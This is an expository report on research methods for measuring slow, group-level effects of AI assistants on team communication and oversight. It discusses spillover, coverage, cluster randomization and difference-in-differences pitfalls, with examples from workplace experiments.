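# Measuring slow effects of AI assistants on how groups communicate and decide

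## What counts as a slow effect on a group

AI assistants are systems built on language models that people use for their own tasks. They include chatbots, coding agents, tools inside office software and members of group chats. Much of the early research on them measured how one person did at one task. Newer research looks at groups, including whether colleagues still talk to each other as much, where they get their knowledge, and who checks the work before it goes out. Some of these changes may take months to appear, and the first step in measuring them is to decide what counts as a slow effect.

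A hypothetical team of eight software engineers gets a coding assistant in January. Before then, they asked one another about 40 questions a week. They ask 38 a week in the first month with the assistant and 24 by December. Nobody decided on this change. It happened because each engineer found, a little more often every month, that asking the assistant was quicker.

An assistant's effect on a group is the difference between what the group did with it and what the group would have done over the same period without it. This team's questions fell by 16 a week, to 24 in December, but its product also matured over the year, and a mature product raises fewer questions. If the team would have been down to 36 a week by December without the assistant, the effect in December is 24 minus 36, or 12 fewer questions a week. Nobody can observe the 36, because this team did get the assistant. A researcher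 has to estimate it, for instance from similar teams that had to wait for the assistant. Difference in differences does this by subtracting the change in the waiting teams from the change in the teams that have the assistant.

A slow effect is a change that an assistant causes and that grows with time or accumulated use, so that its early size differs from its later size. In symbols, let $Y_1(s)$ be what the group does after $s$ months with the assistant and $Y_0(s)$ what it would have done at that same moment without it. The effect at month $s$ is

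$$\delta(s) = Y_1(s) - Y_0(s).$$

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) call this function the effect curve in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials in which groups switch to a treatment at different dates. An effect is slow if $\delta(s)$ moves away from zero over some later stretch of the curve. For the engineers, $\delta(s)$ goes from −2 in the first month to −12 in the twelfth.

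*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published definition to this one. It defines longitudinal effects as impacts that become stronger, or only appear, over longer periods of interaction. The paper covers one person talking to a chatbot. Studying a team requires some further definitions because its members affect each other.

### Four time paths

The table shows four possible shapes of the effect curve for the engineers, measured in questions per week gained or lost relative to the missing comparison.

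| Time path | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate step | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Novelty effect that fades | −10 | −4 | −1 |
| Steady growth | −2 | −7 | −12 |
| Reversal of sign | +4 | −2 | −8 |

When a measurement is taken hardly matters if the effect is an immediate step, but it matters a great deal for the other paths, and a two-hour laboratory session captures only the start of the curve. The step and the steady growth both average −7 over the year, so a single yearly figure cannot distinguish a team that settled in January from one that is still changing in December. Kenny and colleagues also urge caution in comparing such averages across studies, because studies of different lengths average over different stretches of the curve.

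A novelty effect is a response to newness that wears off. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe it as a desire to use new technology that diminishes over time. They contrast it with a primacy effect, in which engagement grows as people adopt the technology. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) uses the standard example of phone notifications, which people respond to at first, then learn to ignore or switch off. Opinions are as prone to this as behavior. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a new AI tool may get better ratings in a short evaluation simply because it is new. Under the definition above, a pure novelty effect is not slow, since it moves toward zero.

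A slow effect is hard to detect when a novelty effect fades at the same time. Suppose the engineers' early enthusiasm contributes −10, −4 and −1 at the three readings, while a gradual change of habit contributes 0, −6 and −9. The total is −10 every time, so a chart shows an immediate step, even though habit has almost entirely replaced enthusiasm as the cause. Detecting this would require more detailed data on who asks what and why they stopped.

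An assistant's effect on a team could reverse sign over time. People might ask each other more questions in the first month, while they learn how to use the assistant well, and fewer after that. How often to expect such reversals is less clear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists in online experiments, most of whom thought reversals were rare. They also suspected that the published literature overstates their frequency because reversals are more interesting to read about, and they placed the exceptions in a few areas, such as changes to content quality and pricing. This is a reasonable prior for a website feature that mostly affects users individually, but a weaker one for a tool that changes how colleagues deal with each other, which those experiments did not study.

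Kenny and colleagues describe one variant of these paths, a delayed effect, in which nothing happens for the first period or two and then the full effect arrives almost at once. This report counts it as slow because it shows up in a later measurement but not in an early one.

### What can look the same

Four other things could take the engineers from 40 questions to 24.

The simplest of them is a calendar trend, such as the maturing product, a reorganization or a quiet season. Such a trend changes what the team would have done anyway, so it is part of $Y_0$, and a good estimate of $Y_0$ removes it. That estimate is hard to get from teams that all started on the same day. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) distinguishes calendar time, counted from a fixed date, from exposure time, counted from the day a particular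 group started. When every group starts together, the two rise together, so the before-and-after record of those groups cannot show which one the change follows.

An upgrade of the model is harder to deal with. Suppose the vendor switches in September to a new model that can answer questions about the team's own code, and colleagues then ask each other fewer questions. The assistant caused the drop, but accumulated exposure to it didn't, because a team that first got the assistant in September would show the same drop straight away. Lee and colleagues separate events that change the outcome for everybody from events that change the size of the treatment effect on a given date. An upgrade is the second kind, so subtracting the change in teams without the assistant won't remove its effect. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same date helps. So does holding the model fixed, which *Principles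 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, though a team kept on one model for a year ends up testing a product that nobody else still uses. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) also suggests giving people occasional short tasks without AI, or with a standard version of it, to see what has changed in the people themselves.

Staff turnover can also change the total without anyone changing their habits. Of the original 40 questions, two junior engineers might have asked 11 each and six senior engineers 3 each. If the juniors leave and two experienced engineers who also ask 3 each replace them, the total falls to 24. Sadeghi and colleagues raise the same problem for software experiments, where the people with the longest exposure are probably the most loyal users, so a trend across days of exposure may only reflect who is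 still around. But the assistant can also cause the turnover. If the manager stops hiring juniors because the assistant does their work, the fall in questions is a real effect on the team, though not on any one of its members, and a study that follows only the people who stayed will miss it.

Last, what gets recorded can change. The engineers might move their quick questions from the team chat to voice calls, which would lower the count in the chat log. An assistant that transcribes meetings could raise the count by recording spoken questions for the first time. The trial guidelines class this as instrumentation, a change in the measuring procedure between one reading and the next. Less obviously, the meaning of the count can change while the procedure stays the same. If the assistant takes over the simple lookups, the 24 questions that remain are the hard ones, and they may involve more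 real conversation than 40 easy ones did.

### Outcomes that belong to the group

Some team measures, such as typing speed or the quality of each person's messages, are averages of individuals. A researcher can score each member separately and combine the scores. A group-level outcome cannot be measured this way because it depends on how the members' contributions relate to each other. Kozlowski and Klein (2000), in *A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations*, similarly distinguish composition, where members do much the same thing and the group's result is their sum or average, from compilation, where the result depends on the pattern of different contributions. Team performance can be either, depending on how the work fits together.

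An assistant's effects on individuals and on the group can move in opposite directions. Members may write better while the group hears fewer distinct views. For example, eight engineers each post a written proposal before every design meeting. Reviewers give the proposals an average of 5 out of 10 for clarity and argument, and the eight proposals contain six distinct approaches. A year later, all eight engineers draft with the assistant. The average score has risen to 7 and nobody's score has fallen, but the eight proposals now contain only three distinct approaches.

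*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the novelty of a single item, measured by its distance from what came before, from the diversity of a set, measured by how much its members differ from one another. According to the paper, when many people use the same model, each gets something close to the kind of answer the model produces most often, so the individual pieces improve but become more alike. A reviewer who reads only one proposal could not detect this loss of diversity.

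Whether a drop from six approaches to three harms a team depends on which approaches are lost. Losing three bad ideas just leaves the team with less to read, but better prose doesn't make up for losing an objection that would have prevented a serious mistake. Researchers therefore need to measure the quality of the group's decisions, as well as count its distinct views, before they can call the decline harmful.

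The example does rule out inferring what happens to a group from its members' scores. Kozlowski and Klein call this inference the atomistic fallacy, and research in this field risks committing it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, lists among its limitations that it infers organizational effects from studies of individuals. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that individual patterns of use can add up to changes in teams and organizations. That may well be right, but researchers need to measure whether the individual patterns do add up to such changes.

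Kozlowski and Klein also give a reason to expect group-level effects to be slow. Influence from the top down, such as a new rule, can reach individuals quickly. Effects that start with individuals take longer because they have to pass through many interactions before they characterize the group. An engineer can start asking the assistant questions in one morning, but it takes many weeks for the team to stop expecting questions or to drop the weekly session where people used to bring them. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish habits that workers can change independently, such as how they handle email, from habits that need coordination, such as meetings.

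### Exposure, coverage and spillover

Exposure is how long a person or group has had access to the assistant and how much they have used it. Two engineers who have both had access for twelve months have very different exposure if one uses the assistant hourly and the other tried it twice. Claiming that an effect grows with time is therefore different from claiming that it grows with accumulated use.

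Coverage is the share of a person's close colleagues who also have the assistant. Dillon and colleagues measured it for a Microsoft office assistant as the share of a worker's coworkers who held a license. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) gives a more general statistical measure, which can be either the proportion of treated people around a person or a weighted proportion in which closer contacts count for more. (Statisticians call the rule for calculating this number an "exposure mapping", but "exposure" has a different meaning here.) In the design meeting, if only one of the eight engineers drafts with the assistant, the other seven still develop their proposals separately. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studies how diversity varies with the share of a population that has adopted the tool.

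Spillover is an effect that the assistant has on people without it, through colleagues who have it. An engineer without the assistant may ask fewer questions because her colleagues now paste its answers into a shared document, or because she is tired of hearing "did you try the assistant?" *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) sorts people into four conditions by whether they have the treatment themselves and whether any of their peers do. Here is what one engineer's weekly questions in December might look like in each condition, assuming for simplicity that either none or all of her colleagues have the assistant.

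| | Colleagues lack it | Colleagues have it |
|---|---|---|
| **She lacks it** | 4.5 | 4 |
| **She has it** | 4 | 3 |

If the whole team gets the assistant, she goes from 4.5 questions to 3, a loss of 1.5, and a team of eight engineers like her loses 12. A researcher who compares people with and without the assistant inside a team where nearly everybody has it would compare 3 with 4 and find a loss of 1. This misses a third of the effect, because the person without the assistant has already changed too. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) therefore defines effects against a world in which no one gets the treatment. The total then splits into a direct effect of her own access (from 4 to 3) and a spillover from her colleagues' access (from 4.5 to 4). The effect on a team is the difference from the whole team going without the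 assistant, and a comparison with one member going without usually gives a different answer.

The unit of analysis is what a study counts as one observation, such as a person, a pair of colleagues, a team or a firm. Ten teams of eight contain 80 people, but a study of how many distinct views a team hears has ten observations. Counting 80 makes the result look far more certain than it is, and the trial guidelines warn about the same mistake when teammates influence each other. The organization chart may not show the right unit. Kozlowski and Klein advise choosing the unit to fit the phenomenon being studied, since the people who trade advice often work in different departments.

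Three outcomes matter most for the groups in this field, and the engineers' missing questions could belong to any of them. The broadest is contact between colleagues, which researchers usually track through ties, meaning recorded working contacts between two people, such as an email, a chat or a shared meeting. Knowledge sharing covers what passes along those ties, especially help-seeking, which means approaching a colleague for information, advice or feedback on a work problem. Collective oversight is how a group checks work before accepting it, including who checks, how closely, and who can object. A question like "does this look right to you?" involves all three. When an engineer asks the assistant instead, the team loses a contact and a colleague loses the chance to learn what she is working on. The team may also lose a check, depending on how good the assistant's answer is and whether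 anyone else looks at the code before it ships.

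## Random assignment, and how many colleagues have the assistant

Suppose a company can pay for the assistant for only 200 of its 400 engineers. If managers chose who got it, they would probably pick the keenest engineers first, who may have been asking colleagues fewer questions anyway. If the company draws lots instead, the two groups differ only by chance, and with 200 people in each, those differences mostly even out. A reorganization or a quiet season affects both groups alike. As long as the company keeps to the result of the draw, the average among the engineers without the assistant (the control group) can stand in for $Y_0(s)$, what the others would have done without it.

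Because of spillover, randomly assigning the assistant to individuals measures only its effect on a person when about half of her colleagues also have it, not its effect on a team when everyone has it.

That limit hardly matters where people work alone. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly assigned individual customer service agents to work with or without an assistant that diagnoses a customer's problem and proposes solutions. An agent's chat with a customer depends little on whether colleagues have the assistant, whereas a meeting depends on everyone in it.

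### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

Dillon and colleagues ran their experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to the email, document and video meeting software that these workers already used. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random among workers it had recruited for the study. Most firms kept to the random assignment for about six months. Microsoft's software logged how long each worker spent on email, documents and meetings, starting at least four months before the licenses arrived, but the researchers saw none of the content.

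They used difference in differences on top of random assignment, comparing licensed workers with control workers at the same firm. Random assignment already removes the bias, but some people spend far more time on email than others whatever software they have, so subtracting each worker's earlier level removes a lot of noise.

| Hours per week | Before the trial | Assignment effect | Effect for regular users |
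|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Working-day blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Scheduled video meetings | 5.2 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Recurring video meetings | 2.3 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

The two columns on the right show different effects. The assignment effect is the average effect of being offered the assistant, whether or not the worker opens it. It is estimated by comparing everyone who won a license with everyone who did not. Because the licenses were drawn at random, workers' choices about how much to use the assistant do not bias this comparison. They could bias a direct comparison of regular users with everyone else, since the busiest emailers may choose differently.

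The researchers got around this by using the draw itself. They counted a worker as a regular user if she used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the licenses arrived, and in effect they divided:

$$\text{effect of regular use} = \frac{\text{assignment effect}}{\text{regular users among the licensed} - \text{regular users among the controls}}$$

The denominator is a difference in shares, and its second term isn't zero because some control workers got licenses anyway. The published figures imply that the difference was about 0.36, since 1.29 divided by 0.36 gives the 3.6 hours. The result applies to the people who became regular users because they were given a license.

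The division assumes that a license changes nothing for a worker who stays below the cutoff, which looks too strong here. More than 90% of the licensed workers used Copilot at least once, and the average one used it in 41% of the weeks. If workers below the cutoff also saved some time, the division attributes their savings to the regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high. A 2026 update of the paper also suggests this. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the update counts as users the 80% of licensed workers who used the tool in the second half of the trial, and finds that they saved about two hours a week. The assignment effect barely changed, from 1.3 hours to about 1.4. Assignment effects are therefore a better starting point for comparing studies, because the effect of use depends heavily on who counts as a user.

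The effect on email appeared in the first month and lasted through the trial. Weekly use peaked at 55% of licensed workers when the licenses arrived, then fell to around 37% in the final two months. The effect of assignment may have held steady while use fell because people who kept using Copilot saved more time each week as they learned, or because the early users who stopped had never saved much. The monthly averages are consistent with both explanations.

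### Why meetings did not change

Workers used Copilot in video meetings more than anywhere else, mainly for summaries and follow-up items, but they did not spend less time in meetings. Licensed workers spent about five minutes a week more in scheduled meetings than control workers, with a 95% confidence interval from half a minute less to ten minutes more.

Dillon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that workers can change how they handle email on their own but must coordinate with others to change a meeting. Some of the smaller results fit this explanation. Licensed workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did the same email work in less time. They were also slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which a person can decide alone.

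The rival explanation is that demand for meetings offset the time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a first report on 56 of the firms, suggests that teams may move more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings if Copilot makes them more useful. The time saved on one meeting would then go into another, and total meeting time would not change even if every team could coordinate perfectly.

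The later paper tested this by checking whether the mix of meetings people attended had changed, as it should if they were using meetings in new ways. Time in recurring meetings hardly changed. Attendance at large meetings rose, but only in the first month, probably because firms held training sessions for the new tool. These results are only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because a team could start brainstorming in the weekly hour it already had, and the logs would show no difference. The first report also found as many firms with significant decreases in meeting time as with significant increases. Some of these would occur by chance among 56 firms, but there could also be real changes that cancel out in the average.

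Giving the tool to more of each team would better distinguish the two explanations. If coordination is the obstacle, meeting time should start to change once most of a team has the tool. If demand absorbs the time saved, meeting time should stay the same no matter how many team members have it.

Coverage in the experiment was low. The researchers used the logs to identify each worker's closest colleagues, up to 15 people and seven on average. For the median worker, only 11.9% of these colleagues had a license, which usually meant one person. The researchers split the sample at that median. Licensed workers saved 1.4 hours of email a week in the high-coverage half and 1.2 in the low-coverage half, and meeting time did not change significantly in either. The most suggestive result was that licensed workers in the high-coverage half finished documents with several contributors 54 hours sooner,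 counting nights and weekends, against 18 hours sooner in the low-coverage half. But the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because the experiment did not randomize coverage. Before the trial, workers in one half already spent 5.8 hours a week in meetings, against 4.6 in the other.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes the split to suggest that real shifts in working practices need firm-wide strategies. That may be true, but this experiment gives it little support. Average coverage in the high half was only 37%, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

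### A norm that needs four colleagues

A small calculation gives a sense of how little a trial like this could have picked up. Suppose a worker has seven close colleagues, and her team shortens its weekly meeting only if at least four of the seven have the assistant. If each colleague has it independently with probability $p$, the chance of reaching four is

$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k} p^k (1-p)^{7-k}.$$

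With $p$ at 11.9%, this comes to about 0.5%, or one worker in 200. With $p$ at 37% it is about 23%, and at 80% it is 97%. Roughly tripling coverage, from 11.9% to 37%, raises the chance of a new norm by a factor of 45. An effect with a threshold like this can be nearly absent from a trial and then appear almost everywhere once a firm buys licenses for all its staff.

The threshold of four is invented, and real licenses are not distributed independently. Some firms recruited from a single department, which concentrates licenses and puts more teams over the threshold at the same average coverage. But many workers in the high-coverage half had only one colleague with a license, because one colleague out of three is already 33%, and for these workers the 23% figure is too high.

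Low coverage is one problem, and another is that changes in a team's norms also affect its control workers. Suppose a team does reach four and cuts its weekly meeting from an hour to 30 minutes. Everyone who attends gets 30 minutes back, including the control workers, so comparing them with their licensed teammates shows no difference even though the assistant caused the change. The comparison detects less of the effect as the team adopts the norm more completely. Higher coverage would not fix this as long as treated and control workers attend the same meetings.

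### Assigning whole teams

The obvious remedy is to randomize whole teams. Everyone on a chosen team gets the assistant and nobody on a control team does, so colleagues can change a habit together while the control teams keep the old one.

*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The treatment group worked for three months with an assistant customized with the firm's own knowledge. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a secondary account of the experiment, adds that the assistant ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could answer questions about customer histories, product specifications and past communications.

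The outcome was each person's position in two networks, one of collaboration and one of knowledge sharing. The measure was degree centrality, which counts a person's connections, and it covered both colleagues who sought her out and colleagues she approached. HCL Review gives these average gains over the three months:

| Average gain in connections | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
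|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration network | 7.8 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Knowledge-sharing network | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

So contact between colleagues went up, the opposite of what happened to the hypothetical engineers. Specialists (technical support staff) gained more connections in the knowledge network than generalists (sales staff), but generalists gained more in output. According to HCL Review, generalists handled about 3.6 more projects each, an increase roughly 2.5 projects larger than that of specialists.

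Why contact rose is less certain. The first version of the paper proposed that the assistant works as a translator, making it easier to collaborate across specialties, and as a knowledge catalyst, making each person more worth consulting. The revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, drops the translator explanation and proposes instead that the assistant automates some of people's work, which frees up time for colleagues. The experiment and its main results are the same in both versions. Random assignment supports the claim that the treatment increased contact, but it doesn't show which mechanism was responsible. The treatment also involved more than software. HCL Review mentions training sessions and strong backing from the firm's leaders, and people who train together may well get to know each other.

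The study also took only one measurement, after three months, so it doesn't show how the effect changed over time. A higher count in month three could come from a burst of conversation about a new tool or from the start of a lasting change.

### What team assignment costs in precision

People on the same team resemble each other. They share a manager and a workload, and if a big customer leaves, all of them have a slow month. The eighth member of a team therefore adds less information than a stranger would. The standard correction is the design effect,

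$$D = 1 + (m-1)r,$$

where $m$ is the number of people per team and $r$ is the similarity within teams, running from 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of people by $D$ gives the number of independent people who would carry the same information.

The 42 teams had about 7.5 members each. If $r$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 6.5 × 0.1 = 1.65, so the 316 employees give as much information as about 191 independent employees, and the margins of error grow by 28%. If $r$ is 0.3, the equivalent number is about 107. For an outcome that a whole team shares, such as the length of its weekly meeting, $r$ is close to 1 and the equivalent number is about 42, one for each team.

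A researcher who wants more precision needs more teams, because enlarging the existing ones helps surprisingly little. With ten times as many people in the same 42 teams, or 75 per team, the sample would be equivalent to about 375 independent people at $r$ = 0.1, only twice as many as before.

HCL Review reports p-values below 0.001 for the network results, so differences this large would arise less than once in a thousand draws if the assistant had no effect. If that calculation treated all 316 people as independent, a p-value of exactly 0.001 would rise to about 0.01 with $r$ at 0.1 and to about 0.055 with $r$ at 0.3. The main finding probably holds if similarity within teams is moderate, but could be in doubt if it is high.

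All of this assumes that the researchers randomly assigned whole teams, but the two versions of the paper differ on that point. The first says they randomly assigned 42 teams. The revision says they assigned "members of 42 teams," which could mean that people with and without the assistant worked on the same team. In that case, the loss of precision would be smaller, but spillover would be a bigger worry.

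### Could spillover explain the rise in contact?

Spillover is a concern under either reading, because when an employee with the assistant starts consulting a control employee on another team, both of them gain a connection.

The reported gains allow a rough check on how often this happened. Suppose that half of the staff had the assistant, that the control staff started no new connections, and that the treated staff each started $x$, choosing colleagues at random from both groups. A treated employee would gain the $x$ connections she started, plus $x/2$ that other treated people started with her. A control employee would gain $x/2$. The control group's gain should then be a third of the treated group's, or 2.6 collaboration connections, but the reported gain is 1.1. If the other assumptions hold, a gain of 1.1 means that only about a quarter of the new connections went to control staff,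 so people with the assistant apparently connected mostly with each other.

This kind of spillover makes the measured effect slightly too small. If the control group's growth of 1.1 would have happened anyway, the effect on treated staff is the reported difference of 6.7. If all of that growth came from treated colleagues, the effect is 7.8.

Displacement would bias the result in the other direction. Treated employees might have turned to each other and away from control colleagues, who would otherwise have gained more than 1.1 new connections each. Displacement could explain the whole result only if control staff would have gained 7.8 each in a firm without the assistant, and nothing in the published accounts suggests such growth. Some displacement is quite possible, though, and it would matter for the firm as a whole. If treated staff had simply swapped control colleagues for treated ones,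 the firm would have no more contact than before.

The shared connections also violate the design effect's assumption that teams are independent of one another. A new connection between two teams raises the count in both, so even 191 may overstate how much information the 316 employees provide.

This is consistent with the null result for meetings in the Copilot experiment. That study measured hours in scheduled meetings among people who mostly had one licensed colleague. The European firm's study counted whom people worked with and consulted, among staff whose assistant had access to the firm's own records. A person can consult five more colleagues in a month without adding an hour of meetings. Because the two studies differ in tool, coverage, outcome and length, we can't tell which difference explains the contrast in their results.

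### Varying coverage on purpose

A randomized saturation design randomly assigns each team a share of members who will get the assistant, then randomly chooses those members. It can show what share of a team must have the assistant before a change appears, and what happens to the members left out. A study that gives the assistant to all of a team or none of it can show only the effect of full coverage.

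Take teams of eight that each spend five hours a week in meetings. As before, a team adopts a shorter format if everyone in it has at least four colleagues with the assistant, and the format saves one hour. The researchers assign teams to zero, two, six or eight licenses. In this invented example, the results would look like this:

| Licenses in the team | Meeting hours, members with the assistant | Meeting hours, members without it | Gap within the team | Change from teams with no licenses |
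|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | – | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | – | – | −1 |

The gap within teams is zero wherever a researcher can measure it, so a trial that compared teammates would find that the assistant had no effect on meetings. Comparing across teams reveals the one-hour drop that such a trial would miss. It also shows that the change starts between two and six licenses, and that people without the assistant get the full effect. If demand for meetings were keeping the hours up, the last column would be zero in every row.

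Using more levels again reduces precision. If a researcher splits 42 teams over four levels, each level has about ten teams, and so only about ten observations for an outcome that whole teams share. The margin of error for comparing two levels is then about 40% larger than for comparing two halves of the sample. Fewer levels would be sensible for a study of this size, perhaps giving the assistant to none, a third or all of a team's members.

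An existing trial can sometimes supply part of the answer by comparing workers who had the same number of close colleagues in the draw. For example, two workers might each have four, and three of one worker's colleagues win licenses while only one of the other's does. That difference is due only to luck, whereas the median split in the Copilot study also reflected how each firm had recruited people and placed its other licenses. Low coverage limits this approach too, because few workers will have four or more colleagues who won.

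If the engineers get most of their advice from people in other teams, the researcher should assign whole departments or offices, or use contact records to define groups with few connections between them. Because these units are larger than teams, there are fewer of them to assign, and each comparison is less certain.

A trial of slow effects also has to hold the levels for as long as the change might take. Firms don't like to keep a useful tool from some of their teams for a year, and those teams may start using one on their own. Even in the six months of the Copilot study, some control workers obtained licenses, and any of them could use ChatGPT. The study therefore estimated the effect of adding Copilot to whatever people already used. A longer trial needs to record which assistants its control teams use on their own. Otherwise, as the contrast between the teams shrinks over the year, the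 effect will seem to fade.

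## Staggered rollouts and the choice of comparison group

Most firms give a new tool to different departments at different times, perhaps one in March and another in June, or let people start when they like. This is called a staggered rollout. While it is under way, researchers can compare teams that have the assistant with teams still waiting for it, as they would in a trial. But the waiting teams weren't chosen at random, so the estimated effect depends on an assumption about them. It also depends, more than researchers realized until a few years ago, on which teams the analysis compares.

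### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose that while the eight engineers went from 40 questions a week to 24, a second team at the firm waited all year for the assistant and went from 44 to 40. The difference in differences is then

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with assistant}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{waiting}} = (24-40) - (40-44) = -12.$$

Each team's starting level cancels out, so it doesn't matter that the waiting team asked more questions to begin with. The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, the number of questions the first team asked would have changed by the same amount as the waiting team's did. A firm can even give the assistant to its chattiest teams first, as long as chattiness affects only how many questions a team asks and not how fast that number is changing.

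Trends can be parallel on one scale but not on another. If a quiet season cuts questions by 10% everywhere, a team that usually asks 40 a week asks four fewer, and a team that usually asks 20 asks two fewer. Their trends are parallel in percentages but not in counts. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that if the parallel trends assumption holds for one scale, it will generally fail for the other, and that it's often unclear which scale is right.

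The method depends on two other conditions. Teams must not react before the assistant arrives, for example by cancelling their weekly question session in May because they expect the assistant in June. Use of the assistant by some teams must also not affect teams still waiting for it.

### What a flat line before adoption can show

When people adopt an assistant on different dates, "before" and "after" mean different months for different people. An event study therefore lines people up by their own adoption date and produces a separate estimate for each month before and after it, usually relative to the last month before adoption. The later estimates show the effect curve $\delta(s)$. The earlier ones should be close to zero, because an assistant cannot have an effect before anyone has it, and researchers usually present a flat line in those months as support for parallel trends.

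Similar trends before adoption give some support to the parallel trends assumption, but the assumption concerns what would have happened after adoption without the assistant. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, therefore call it "fundamentally untestable." For example, an engineer might start using the assistant in the same month that she moves to a project where she knows nobody. The number of questions she asks colleagues would be steady before the move and then drop because of the move, not the assistant.

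Small drifts are also easy to miss. In simulations from *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the usual test on a sample of 1,000 detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. With monthly periods, a drift that small would hardly affect the first month's estimate, but after twelve months it would add up to 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than many real effects, and would look exactly like a slow effect.

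*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that when trends differ, the bias is larger among samples that pass the test for pre-trends than among all samples. When the test misses a drift, chance has usually hidden it. For instance, if questions were already falling, the last month before adoption may have been unusually high, which made the earlier months look level. The later estimates use that month as their baseline, so they all come out too low.

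The way software draws the chart can mislead as well. Suppose a team's questions fall by one a month relative to the comparison teams, before and after adoption, and the assistant does nothing. Two common kinds of event-study chart would show these values:

| Months since adoption | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month compared with the last one before adoption | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
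| Default for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The top row is a straight line, which clearly shows that the decline began before the assistant arrived. The bottom row is flat until adoption and then falls steadily. As *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) explains, the default compares each month before adoption with the month just before it, but each month after adoption with the last month before adoption. This can easily mislead anyone looking for slow effects, because it makes a constant drift look just like one.

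If the gap between the groups is already changing, a researcher can project that change forward instead of assuming that it stops, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) does. This works better for the first few months than for a whole year, because an error of half a question a month in the slope becomes an error of six questions by month twelve. Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, describes a more cautious approach of reporting how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result and comparing it with the departures before adoption.

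### How a regression can lose a growing effect

For years, researchers mostly analyzed staggered rollouts with one regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \tau D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the number of questions that team $i$ asks in period $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the team's usual level, $\beta_t$ is the effect of period $t$ common to all teams, $D_{it}$ is 1 if the team has the assistant and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The single number $\tau$ is meant to be the assistant's average effect.

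Consider two teams over three periods. Team A adopts in period 2 and team B in period 3, and nothing else is changing.

| Weekly questions to colleagues | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (adopts in period 2) | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Team B (adopts in period 3) | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Each team would have stayed at 20, so the effects are −2 and then −6 for team A and −2 for team B. These average −3.3, but the regression returns 0.

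With these data, the regression result is the average of two differences in differences. Between periods 1 and 2, team A adopts the assistant and team B does not. A's questions fall by 2 and B's don't change, which gives −2, the correct effect. Between periods 2 and 3, team B adopts and its questions also fall by 2. The regression now uses team A as the comparison, because A had the assistant in both periods. But A's questions fall by 4 over this time as its new habits take hold. The regression treats that fall as a change B would have seen even without the assistant, so it calculates B's effect as −2 − (−4) = +2. Averaging this with the −2 from the first comparison gives an overall estimate of 0.

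Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call the second kind of comparison "forbidden" and work out the weights for this case:

$$\tau = \text{effect}_{A2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{effect}_{B3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{effect}_{A3} = -2 - 1 + 3 = 0.$$

The regression gives the effect on team A in period 3 a negative weight. If A's questions had fallen to 10 instead of 14, the regression would have returned +2, which suggests that the assistant makes colleagues talk more. In larger datasets, too, negative weights tend to fall on early adopters late in the study, who have had the longest exposure. If the effect were an immediate step of −2, both comparisons would give −2 and the regression would be right, but it gives the wrong answer when the effect is slow.

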